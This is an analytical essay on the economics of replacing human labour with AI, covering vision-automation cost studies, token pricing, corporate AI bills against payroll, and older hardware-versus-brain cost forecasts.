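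The comparison may understate the large firm's costs, because that firm probably has more systems to connect and more people who must approve the change. But even if everything except staff training cost it ten times as much, set-up and upkeep would come to only about $66 per task. The comparison also overstates the small firm's savings, because it values every freed hour at $120, and a firm with one engineer can't easily use freed hours to reduce its payroll.

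### The 2024 computer-vision study

Svanberg and colleagues, who gave the bakery example, call the break-even workload the "minimum viable scale". They tried to find how much American work exceeded it.

They used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to pick out 414 tasks in private business that image-recognition software might do, such as checking products at the end of an assembly line. They asked people who knew each task for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. They used the answers to estimate how much training data a system would need and what it would cost to build and run for five years. They then compared that cost with five years of pay for the same work in firms of different sizes.

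Engineers were a large part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.87 million over five years at their 5% discount rate. The bakery would save about $65,000 in wages over the same period. At the same saving per baker, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to cover the engineering alone.

They also tried a bare-bones version in which data and computing were free and a small team built the system for $165,000 and maintained it for $122,840 a year. That system would cost about $723,000 over five years, and a bakery would still need about 55 bakers to justify it. In this version, the share of exposed pay worth automating rose from 23% to 49%.

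Sharing a system between firms did more to make automation worthwhile than building it cheaply. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work on its own. If a single system did each task for the whole country, 88% of vision work nationally would be worth automating.

The engineering figures come from one demand-forecasting project that didn't involve images. When Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions one at a time, no change raised the 23% estimate above 33%, so the result doesn't depend heavily on any single cost assumption. However, several costs could be wrong in the same direction.

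#### What the 23% measures

Some news coverage distorted the finding. The Star's headline, *Humans still cheaper than AI in vast majority of jobs, MIT finds* (2024), applied a result about one kind of task to jobs in general. Fortune (2024) quoted the researchers' own wording, which refers to the pay "exposed" to computer vision, but a later Fortune article described the 23% as a share of "roles where vision is a primary part of the work" and said that people were cheaper in the other 77%.

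Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in American non-farm businesses. About 0.4% of all pay went to vision tasks worth automating, and the remaining 1.2%, the "77%", went to vision tasks that were not worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues did not estimate costs for the other 98.4% of pay, which covers nearly all writing, programming and conversation.

About 36% of jobs included at least one exposed task, and 8% included at least one worth automating. A machine could not take over even those 8%, because vision tasks made up no more than 30% of any occupation. Vision was therefore not the main part of the work in any of the roles discussed in the later Fortune article.

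### Choosing how much of a task to automate

Svanberg and colleagues gave each firm two options: a system as accurate as a qualified worker, or no system. Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, let the firm choose any level of accuracy and keep people for whatever the system can't finish. The firm's cost for a task is then

*labour cost without AI × (1 − δr) + cost of the AI system*

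Here δ is the share of the task that depends on sight, and r is the share of that visual work that the system takes over. The firm has fully automated the visual work if r is 1 and partly automated it if r is between 0 and 1. A more accurate system raises r but costs more.

To turn accuracy into saved labour, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal as one of 260 equally likely species. Choosing one takes about eight yes-or-no questions. If a system narrows the list to four, the zoologist has two questions left, so the system has done about three-quarters of the work. In general,

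*r = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the system leaves) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty a worker normally leaves)*

with a maximum of 1.

This assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to remove. Reaction-time experiments support this for quick choices, and studies of reading have found similar patterns. The assumption is less certain for expert work, where the last question can be the hardest. Telling two similar species apart may take longer than ruling out the other 258. If so, the system has saved less than three-quarters of the zoologist's time.

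#### The rising price of accuracy

To find out what accuracy costs, Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of model size, number of categories and number of example images. They fitted a curve to the results and used it to compare a small system with a medium one. The medium system had four times the data. Its model was twenty times larger and trained for five times as many steps, so training took about a hundred times as much computation.

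| Task | Visual work replaced by small system | Visual work replaced by medium system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

On the simple task, the first system automates 80% of the work and the upgrade adds only 11 percentage points. If the upgrade cost $500,000, it would pay for itself only if the visual work cost more than about $4.7 million over the system's life. A firm that spent $2 million on the work would do better to keep the first system and have people do the rest, while an industry that spent $200 million would save about $21 million by upgrading.

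#### Firm-level and shared systems

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people who knew those occupations and got an average of about ten answers per task. They asked how often workers normally make mistakes and how often workers would make them if guessing blindfolded. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involved and how many categories each judgement had, and five researchers checked the estimates.

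When each firm has to build its own system, 10.8% of the pay for exposed work is worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, so nearly all the savings go to a few very large employers.

If the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared each system, the share would rise to 96.7%. If the whole economy shared one system per task, the share would be 99.6%, and full automation would account for 95.8%. The savings would still be less than 4% of all American pay, because most work doesn't depend on recognising images.

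Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Martin Fleming, one of the group, calls it "pervasive" in Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce*. Their figures support this conclusion much better for firms acting alone than for shared systems. Partial automation provides about 78% of the savings when each firm builds its own system, but only about 4% when the whole economy shares systems. In this model, firms mostly stop short of full automation because they have too little work to justify the cost of the last few points of accuracy.

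Very complex tasks are an exception. Zoologists spend about 7% of their time classifying animals into some 260 categories, and even a system shared across their industry would do only part of that work, saving about 5% of their time. Airport security screeners, by contrast, mostly sort what they see into fewer than ten categories, and shared systems would replace about 24% of their time, almost all of it through full automation.

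The 23% and 11% estimates rest on different assumptions, so the fall is not evidence that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. Li and colleagues assumed higher engineering costs (about $3.49 million over five years), more frequent retraining, and accuracy equal to a typical worker's instead of the worst acceptable one. They also counted only the visual part of each task. Both studies used the same engineering project and computing price, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

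The balance between partial and full automation also depends on the cost of training, and one of the published inputs for that cost appears to be wrong. Li and colleagues list the chip's speed as four trillion operations an hour, but a chip of the type they describe performs that many each second. This may be only a labelling error, but if they used the listed figure in the calculation, they overstated the computing cost of accuracy and therefore the case for stopping at partial automation.

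### General agents bought by the token

A firm that buys tokens avoids the cost of training a model, which is the largest fixed cost in both studies. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats AI as a per-project cost that rises with the size of the model. Buying tokens therefore moves spending from F to c in the break-even formula and sharply lowers the minimum workload.

In *Artificial Effort* (2026), a cheap Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, reached 78% accuracy on a set of image-based tasks at an average cost of $0.03. If the bakery paid $0.03 per check and made 30,000 checks a year, it would spend $900 to save about $14,400 in wages. Over five years, that would leave about $61,000 for set-up and upkeep, or roughly 500 hours of an engineer's time. A small contractor might be able to do the work on that budget, whereas under the 2024 assumptions nobody could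 build a custom system for that amount.

Workers surveyed by Svanberg and colleagues put the minimum acceptable accuracy at 92% on average. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but with a model that is 78% accurate, the bakery would probably still need a person to check for spoiled ingredients.

General models already handle a wide range of text-based work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that their success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. A firm can spread much of the cost of integration and training for a general agent over many kinds of work, whereas it has to recover the cost of a custom-built vision system from the one task that system does. The small firm in the earlier example had a hundred tasks a year, just short of the 114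 it needed. A second use for the agent could make up the difference if it required little extra set-up.

Svanberg and colleagues expected general models to be unable to do much specialised work, because much of the necessary data is private. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No outside provider would have enough pictures of that firm's products. The manufacturer could now send catalogue pages to a general model with each photograph, but it would pay for the extra tokens every time, and someone would have to keep the catalogue up to date and test the answers.

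Costs like these can still rule out a deployment. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reverses the break-even calculation to find the most an organisation can afford to spend up front. For the small firm, that limit is about $39,500, but it needs $48,960. The study applied the same test to security operations centres, the teams that handle alerts about possible cyberattacks, and found most deployments unprofitable. The exceptions were accurate models bought from a provider, with low up-front costs and little uncertainty about the results. At typical alert volumes, centres that ran models on their own hardware spent more on chips than they saved.

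Neil Thompson, who worked on both vision studies, calls the effort of fitting AI into a workplace a "last mile problem", according to Krass. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the 2024 framework, predicted that automation would slow after the first profitable tasks until costs fell substantially or new business models appeared. Selling general models by the token is one such business model, and it spreads the cost of training over all customers.

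Li and colleagues' headline figures of 11% and 99.6% therefore both fit a general agent poorly. The 11% is too low for work the agent can already do, because it assumes that each firm pays to build a system, while the 99.6% is too high because the shared cost leaves out each firm's own integration work. Svanberg and colleagues' bare-bones case is closer, since it treats data and computing as free but includes the cost of a small team. Its 49% is probably also too low, because its cost of $723,000 is about five times what the small firm in the example would pay for set-up and upkeep over five years. But the percentage is for vision tasks, and nobody has produced an equivalent for the work that language models do.

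#### Partial automation without training costs

The steep price of accuracy doesn't disappear when a provider trains the model. A firm that buys tokens still chooses between cheap and expensive models, and between short and long runs. Suppose it has these options for the $480 task:

| Tokens per task | Success rate | Extra cost | Saving on redone work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 80% | | |
| $50 | 90% | $35 | $48 |
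| $120 | 95% | $70 | $24 |

The firm should pay for the first upgrade but not the second, and have the engineer redo the 10% of tasks that fail. A larger workload wouldn't change this decision. In Li and colleagues' model, the cost of better accuracy is mostly fixed, so a firm with enough work can spread it over many tasks and automate fully. But a firm that pays for accuracy by the token spends the extra $70 on every task, whether it has a hundred tasks or 5,000. The second upgrade would be worthwhile only if its extra cost fell below $24 per task or if redoing a failed task cost more than $1,400.

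## Reading company AI bills against payroll

In 2026 several companies reported spending more on AI than on staff. Those reports can be consistent with the tests in which an agent's tokens cost a few per cent of what a person would, because payroll shrinks as agents replace staff. Suppose a firm employs ten engineers at $204,000 each, or $2.04 million a year, and moves nine engineers' work to agents at $50,000 a year per engineer replaced. It then pays $450,000 for AI and $204,000 for the remaining engineer. The AI bill is 2.2 times payroll, but the firm's total costs have fallen by 68%.

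A firm that kept all ten engineers and wasted $4.5 million on tokens would have the same ratio. To judge a bill, we need to know what work the firm got for the money and whether it would otherwise have paid people to do that work.

### Bills larger than payroll

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that his team's compute cost "far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* points out that he didn't specify whether he meant the total or the cost of an average worker's output. The total seems more likely, because Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, which requires large amounts of compute to train and test models, however many people the team employs. Much of the bill is probably a research expense, like laboratory equipment, so it is weak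 evidence of whether a machine is cheaper than a person at the same task.

Swan AI, a four-person startup, reportedly received a $113,000 bill from Anthropic for one month. Its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, boasted about the bill on LinkedIn, saying the company was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". The bill comes to $28,250 per person, compared with $17,000 a month for the engineer in the $480 task.

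Bar-Joseph presents the spending as a substitute for hiring, so the comparison with payroll is fairer here than for Catanzaro's team. If the agents did tasks like the $480 one and succeeded at 80% of them, the firm could afford $294 of inference per task after paying $90 for instructions and checking. The bill would then break even at about 384 tasks a month. Writing the instructions and checking the results for that many tasks would take about 51% of the four people's productive time. The bill could therefore save the firm money, but Bar-Joseph's boast includes only the cost. If some of the tokens ran a product for customers, that part of the bill didn't replace staff.

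*‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (Bellan, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Mercor, another startup, made a similar claim about tokens for internal agents. The word "internal" suggests that the figure excludes customers' use, but it is still a total given without any measure of output.

Uber's case is different because its AI spending exceeded a budget, not its payroll. A few months into the year, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already". Uber had encouraged engineers to use AI coding tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, and ranked them by usage. The overrun shows that Uber's forecast was too low, but not that the tools cost more than engineers.

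Uber's AI coding tools probably cost far less than its engineers. *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* (Orosa) reports that Claude Code spread across roughly 5,000 engineers and that heavy users spent up to $2,000 a month. If all 5,000 had spent that much, the bill would have been $10 million a month, or $30 million a quarter. Even this high estimate is only about 3% of the $951 million Uber spent on research and development in the first quarter of 2026 (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*).

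An internal agent at Uber wrote about 1,800 code changes a week without human help, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026). But autonomous agents produced only about 10% of Uber's code, so engineers were mostly using AI to help with their own work. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said he couldn't yet connect the rising use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers.

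Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, recommends spending heavily on AI. He would be alarmed if an engineer who earns $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens (The Decoder, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*). At Nvidia's conference in March, he explained that tokens worth half an engineer's base pay could amplify the engineer's work ten times (Fortune, 2026).

Huang's target is for spending, and Nvidia benefits when companies buy more compute, but he does also specify an output. If an engineer on $500,000 did ten times as much work with $250,000 of tokens, each unit of work would cost 85% less. If the engineer did only 20% more, each unit would cost 25% more. The engineer would have to do 50% more work for the tokens to break even.

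### What most firms spend

AI bills comparable to payroll are rare. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 American businesses. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put typical spending among the top 1% of firms at $7,449 per employee per month, or about $89,000 a year. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month, or about $137 a year.

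Tunguz repeated these figures as spending per engineer, but Ramp calculated them per employee. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If that share held at a top firm where half the staff were engineers, $89,000 per employee would be about $129,000 per engineer.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October the top 1% of firms were spending $10,200 per employee per month on AI, the top 10% $801 and the median firm $16.32. The figure for the top 1% is volatile because it covers so few firms. It fell by almost 10% in August, and Ramp revised July's estimate from about $7,400 to $8,000 when late transactions arrived.

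A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found the same pattern. More than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. A few large spenders pulled the average up to $3,108, more than fifteen times what the typical firm planned.

One way to compare these sums is by the extra output needed to cover them. If a person costs $17,000 a month, AI that costs $1,700 a month pays for itself once it adds 10% to that person's output. The table applies this calculation to several of the cases and to Meta, which SemiAnalysis estimates spends around $50,000 a year per employee on AI at list prices.

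| Firm or group | AI spending per person per month | Extra output needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16 | 0.1% |
| Top 10% of firms | $801 | 5% |
| Uber's heavy users | Up to $2,000 | 12% |
| Meta | About $4,200 | 25% |
| Top 1% of firms | $10,200 | 60% |
| Swan AI | $28,250 | 166% |

A Microsoft study of coding agents found 24% more merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted), according to Larridin, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. If the extra changes were as valuable as the others, the gain would cover about $4,080 a month in AI spending. That is enough for Uber's heavy users and almost enough for Meta, but less than half of what the top 1% spend.

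The top 1% may not need a 60% gain, though, because not all of their AI spending is on tools for staff. Ramp's definition also includes rented chips and tokens bought through an API, the connection that lets one program use another (TechInformed). A software company buys both to run its own products. Tunguz's comparison with Anthropic has the same problem to a greater degree. Its figure of $515,000 of compute per engineer comes from multiplying a senior engineer's cost by 2.3, the ratio of compute to staff costs at companies like Anthropic. That compute includes training models and serving customers.

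### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects developers to use more tokens, suppliers to charge by use instead of charging a fixed fee per user, and model prices to rise as suppliers try to become profitable. Its announcement includes no dollar figures, so it is unclear how much spending would have to grow to reach that level.

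The forecast may already have come true at a few firms. The top 1% spend $10,200 per employee a month, or $122,400 a year, which is 90% of the median developer's salary of $135,980. If half of the employees were engineers and accounted for 72% of the spending, the cost per engineer would be about $176,000 a year.

For other firms, that point still looks distant. Spending would have to rise almost 700-fold at the median firm and about 14-fold at the top 10%. Average monthly token spending has grown nearly that fast before, rising 13-fold in the year to January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. But total AI spending grew by only 1.65% in October, and at that monthly rate a 14-fold rise would take more than 13 years. Prices had also been falling since March, contrary to Gartner's expectation. A single month is weak evidence of a trend, but it makes the forecast doubtful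 for all but the heaviest spenders.

Even if Gartner is right, AI could still be worth buying. An AI bill of $135,980 for a developer who costs $204,000 in total would pay for itself if it added 67% to the developer's output.

### Who is using the tokens

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) conclude from Ramp customers' data that employees start and supervise most AI work. Agents doing the work of absent staff could run at weekends, but Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If use were constant around the clock, Sunday's share would be 14.3%.

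The weekly pattern is better evidence of when people start agents than of how closely they supervise them. An agent given a task on Tuesday morning can work alone for five hours and add nothing to Sunday's usage. An agent that replaces customer service staff would also be busiest when customers are. But the falling weekend share is hard to reconcile with automated "software factories" that need nobody to start them.

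Firms that buy AI also don't seem to be shrinking. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that employment grew by 10% at firms that adopted AI, in a sample of more than 21,000 firms. This doesn't show that AI caused the hiring, because growing firms may be more likely to buy new tools. But it does suggest that firms pay most of these AI bills on top of payroll, and need extra output to justify them.

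### Rising bills and falling unit costs

A firm's AI bill is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose an agent costs $100 per task and the firm gives it 100 tasks a year, so the bill is $10,000. If the cost per task then falls by 85%, to $15, and the firm gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year, the bill rises by 50%, to $15,000.

Many of the new tasks may be ones that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. A firm wouldn't spend $480 of an engineer's time on a repair worth $150. With an agent, $15 of tokens and $90 of instructions and checking would buy an 80% chance of success, worth $120 on average. The firm would gain $15 on average, and its AI bill would grow with no saving on salaries.

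Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a study by the consultancy Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large.

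Ramp's customers show the same effect over a shorter period. In October the average price of a million tokens fell by 21%, but spending rose slightly, which implies that firms used nearly 30% more tokens.

None of this proves that work got cheaper, because the number of tokens used per task can change. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as a model uses to answer questions about code. If a firm replaces a chatbot with an agent, its cost per task can rise even if the price per token halves. Bain's figures could reflect more tasks, more tokens per task or both, and only a count of finished tasks would show which.

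### Metering, caps and cheaper models

Suppliers' new pricing made the bills harder to ignore. Anthropic moved business customers from a flat fee to charges based on use, and GitHub introduced metered credits for its coding assistant, Copilot. A firm paying a flat fee can encourage its staff to use as much as they like, because extra runs cost it nothing. With metering, each run adds to the bill, and the amount is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task could differ 30-fold in the tokens they used, so a task that costs $2 one day might cost $60 the next.

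Many firms responded by capping AI spending. Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month for AI coding tools (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Meta and AT&T also imposed limits, and Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked staff by AI use (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' allowance from $300 to $200 a day. If so, the lower limit is still generous, at about $4,200 over a month of 21 working days.

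Other firms sent easy work to cheaper models. Some of Ramp's customers made a standard model the company-wide default, and the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model and the most capable and expensive on sale in July, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*).

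The savings from a cheaper model depend on the cost of redoing the additional tasks it fails. If it cuts the token cost of the $480 task from $15 to $3, the switch saves money only if the success rate falls by less than 2.5 percentage points. With the same saving on a task that an engineer could redo in fifteen minutes, the rate could fall by 40 points before the firm lost money. It therefore makes sense to route work by difficulty instead of giving everyone the cheapest model.

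Uber combined several of these measures. It changed its default model, showed engineers what they were spending, and made more use of caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, at a lower price. In August Naga said that four times as many employees were using advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen.

Naga didn't say whether Uber's total use had gone up or down. Cost per token can mislead when a firm relies on caching. If a run uses a million tokens at $10 per million and then rereads nine million cached tokens at $1 per million, its average cost falls from $10 to $1.90 per million, but its bill rises from $10 to $19.

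### The case against caps

Mohen and Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argue that firms should ask what finished work costs instead of how many tokens each employee may use. One of their portfolio companies received a quote of $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built one made it in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $120 an hour, their 72 hours of work would cost $8,640, bringing the total with tokens to about $9,000, or 15% of the quote. This is a single success story from people who invest in technology, but the saving is large.

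They also argue that a firm can recover from overspending within a quarter, but not from falling behind its competitors. That is harder to test, but the arithmetic of a spending cap supports them more clearly. At $15 a task, Uber's $1,500 limit would allow 100 tasks a month. With an 80% success rate, one more task like the $480 one would save the firm $279, but the cap would block it to save $15 of tokens.

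But some use is worth much less than that. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked audio in which staff at the consultancy Accenture identified converting PDFs into slides as a major use of tokens. Accenture has found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for most of the bill in nearly every deployment it has examined. A uniform cap therefore mainly affects the heaviest users, who may be the firm's most productive employees or its most wasteful. A better rule would be to review an employee's work when their AI spending reaches $1,500 a month and raise the limit if the results justify it.

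### Cost per accepted change

For software, the most direct measure of results is the cost of each change that reviewers accept and that lasts:

*cost per accepted change = (engineers' cost + AI bill) / changes merged and not later reversed or rewritten*

Definitions of this measure differ. Unblocked, a company that sells coding tools, includes only AI costs in the numerator. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) summarises an article by the computer maker HPE that uses the total cost of AI-assisted development. The total is better because AI can look expensive when we leave out the cost of engineers.

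A study of 7,548 engineers by the software company Jellyfish shows why. The heaviest AI users merged twice as many changes but used ten times as many tokens, according to baeseokjae, in *Jellyfish AI Coding Productivity Study 2026*. Suppose a light user spends $200 a month on AI and merges ten changes, while a heavy user spends $2,000 and merges twenty. The AI cost per change rises from $20 to $100, but the total cost per change, including $17,000 a month for the engineer, falls from $1,720 to $950. The heavy user would cost less per change until the token bill reached $17,400 a month. This assumes that the tokens caused the extra output. If the best engineers simply use more AI, the saving is smaller.

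It also matters whether changes last. Here is a team of ten engineers before and after it adopts agents, with two possible outcomes:

| | Before | With agents | With agents and more rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' cost per month | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| AI bill per month | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Changes merged | 210 | 260 | 260 |
| Later reversed or rewritten | 10 | 20 | 60 |
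| Cost per accepted change | $850 | $792 | $950 |

In the middle column, the agents add 40 lasting changes for $20,000, or $500 each, compared with the $850 each that the team paid before. In the last column, they add no lasting changes, although the number of merged changes is the same.

Counting changes is also unreliable because a team can raise the count by splitting its work into smaller pieces. Epoch AI instead tried to measure the size of the work by having AI models estimate how long each merged change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors produced more than 24 estimated hours of work on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Dividing cost by these hours would account for the size of changes, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because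 engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

Uber's figures allow a very rough calculation. If the agent's 1,800 changes a week were 10% of all changes, engineers and agents together made about 78,000 a month. The high estimate of AI spending, $10 million a month, would then add at most $128 to the cost of each change, compared with about $1,090 for the engineers at the example rate. AI would have to increase the number of equally useful changes by about 12% to pay for itself. Uber could check the number of changes in its own records, but Macdonald doubted whether the changes were useful, and to find that out the company would have to measure what customers did with the new features.

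## Turning a wage into a price per FLOP and a date

A firm that uses AI agents can compare its bill with the work they have already done. Forecasters began asking when machine labour would become cheaper than human labour decades before such agents were available, so they compared wages with the price of computing power equivalent to a human brain's.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP/s the brain performs (B).
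2. Multiply the wage by the hours a machine would work before it needs replacing. This gives the highest price worth paying for the machine (P).
3. Divide B by P to get the threshold (H), in FLOP/s per dollar.
4. Compare H with the price-performance of current hardware (C), and calculate how long the gap will take to close if price-performance grows by a factor of R each year.

If T is the number of years until hardware reaches the threshold, then

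*H = B / P*

*T = ln(H / C) / ln R*

H is the deployment threshold in a different unit, so the machine becomes worth buying once a dollar buys at least H. A negative T means hardware is already cheap enough.

The resulting date is for hardware, not software. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, describes two extremes. If the brain uses simple algorithms, human-level AI might arrive soon after someone assembles enough hardware. If it depends on algorithms that nobody understands, no realistic amount of hardware would make up for that lack of understanding. Grace thought the truth probably lay somewhere in between, in which case the hardware date is only a partial guide to when to expect AI.

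### An engineer worth $3 million of hardware

One of the simplest versions of this calculation comes from a note that Brown (2002) quoted and answered in *Hardware Progress*, a post to a mailing list for builders of computer clusters. Its writer assumed that a technical professional costs $120,000 a year in total, that a computer can work five times as many productive hours, and that the hardware should pay for itself in five years. The highest price worth paying is therefore 5 × 5 × $120,000, or $3 million.

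The writer took 100 trillion FLOP/s (10¹⁴) as an optimistic estimate of the brain's computing speed. Hardware that fast cost $39.7 million in early 2002, so its price had to fall about 13-fold, or a little under four halvings. The writer expected this to take no more than four years.

Brown, a physicist at Duke University, replied that an algorithm was missing, not processing power. He also thought the hardware estimate was too optimistic because it used the chips' theoretical peak speed. The proposed system's slow memory would cut that speed by a factor of four or more, which adds at least two halvings. For a brain-like program spread over many machines, he expected the network between them to matter more than the speed of each processor, and networks were improving more slowly.

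In January 2003 Dani Eder used the same $3 million figure for a machine that does the work of one design engineer around the clock. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 to 100,000 trillion FLOP/s, which put the threshold between $30,000 and $30 per trillion FLOP/s. He thought computers were 5 to 20 years from those prices and added seven years for firms to put the machines to use, which gave 2015 to 2030. *RE* (mike99, 2003), the reply that preserves Eder's message, calls the economic reasoning sound but the inputs too uncertain to narrow down a date. It also suggests that firms might deploy the new machines faster than they deployed personal computers.

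The five-year payback period in the 2002 note is too long if hardware is getting cheaper quickly. When price-performance grows tenfold every four years, the same computing costs 44% less after one year. A $3 million machine would lose about $1.3 million in value that year while saving $600,000 of labour, so the firm would do better to keep its staff and buy later. At 10% interest, buying makes sense once the machine costs about $1.1 million, because the first year's saving then covers both the interest and the loss of value. But the price would fall from $3 million to $1.1 million in less than two years, so correcting the payback period hardly changes the date.

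### AI Impacts' 2017 calculation

In 2017 AI Impacts carried out the whole procedure, using a range for nearly every input. It assumed a person earns roughly $100 an hour and hardware lasts about three years. A machine running day and night for three years works 26,280 hours, so at that wage it is worth about $2.6 million.

AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Dividing this by $2.6 million gives a threshold of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, and price-performance was growing by somewhere between 16% and 78% a year.

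The earliest date combines the lowest threshold with the best hardware, and the latest combines the highest threshold with the worst:

*T = ln(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / (30 × 10⁹)) / ln 1.16 ≈ −14 years*

*T = ln(13 × 10¹⁰ / (0.3 × 10⁹)) / ln 1.16 ≈ 41 years*

Hardware that could compete with a $100-an-hour person therefore arrived, or will arrive, between 2003 and 2058. The best hardware of 2017 was already 7.5 times better than necessary in the earliest case, but still had to improve more than 400-fold in the latest.

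Both results use the slower growth rate because it puts the crossing further from 2017 in either direction. At 78% a year, the range shrinks to between 3.5 years before the calculation and 10.5 years after it. At the logarithmic midpoint of both ranges, hardware needed to improve about 7.6-fold, which takes 3.5 years at the faster rate and 14 years at the slower one.

AI Impacts also repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. This gave −14 to 22 years with the same range for the brain and −31 to 99 years with a much wider one. It gave the narrower range 60% of the weight and estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already crossed the threshold, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would take longer. These percentages are rough because the weights are a judgement.

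#### One job or several

The $2.6 million figure assumes that the machine has useful work around the clock. If it fills only one person's job, it works 2,080 hours a year and is worth 3 × 2,080 × $100 = $624,000.

| Hours worked per year | Affordable price | Threshold, FLOP/s per dollar | Years from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 | $2.6 million | 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ | −14 to 41 |
| 2,080 | $624,000 | 1.6 to 54 × 10¹⁰ | −4 to 51 |

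With the shorter hours, the price per FLOP must fall a further 4.2-fold, which delays the date by about ten years at the slower growth rate and two and a half at the faster one. The larger machine price applies to a firm with enough work for the machine to replace four people, or to a cloud company that can rent the machine to someone else overnight. For a small firm that buys its own machine, the threshold is closer to $624,000.

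AI Impacts left out interest and running costs. With 10% interest and yearly running costs of an eighth of the purchase price, as for the eight-chip server priced earlier, the round-the-clock machine is worth about $1.7 million instead of $2.6 million. That delays the date by three years at the slower rate and by less than a year at the faster rate.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

An error in the brain estimate shifts the date in the same way as an error in the price, but brain estimates vary far more than price estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the disagreement is about what the computer has to reproduce.

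#### Matching what the brain does

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He wrote that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

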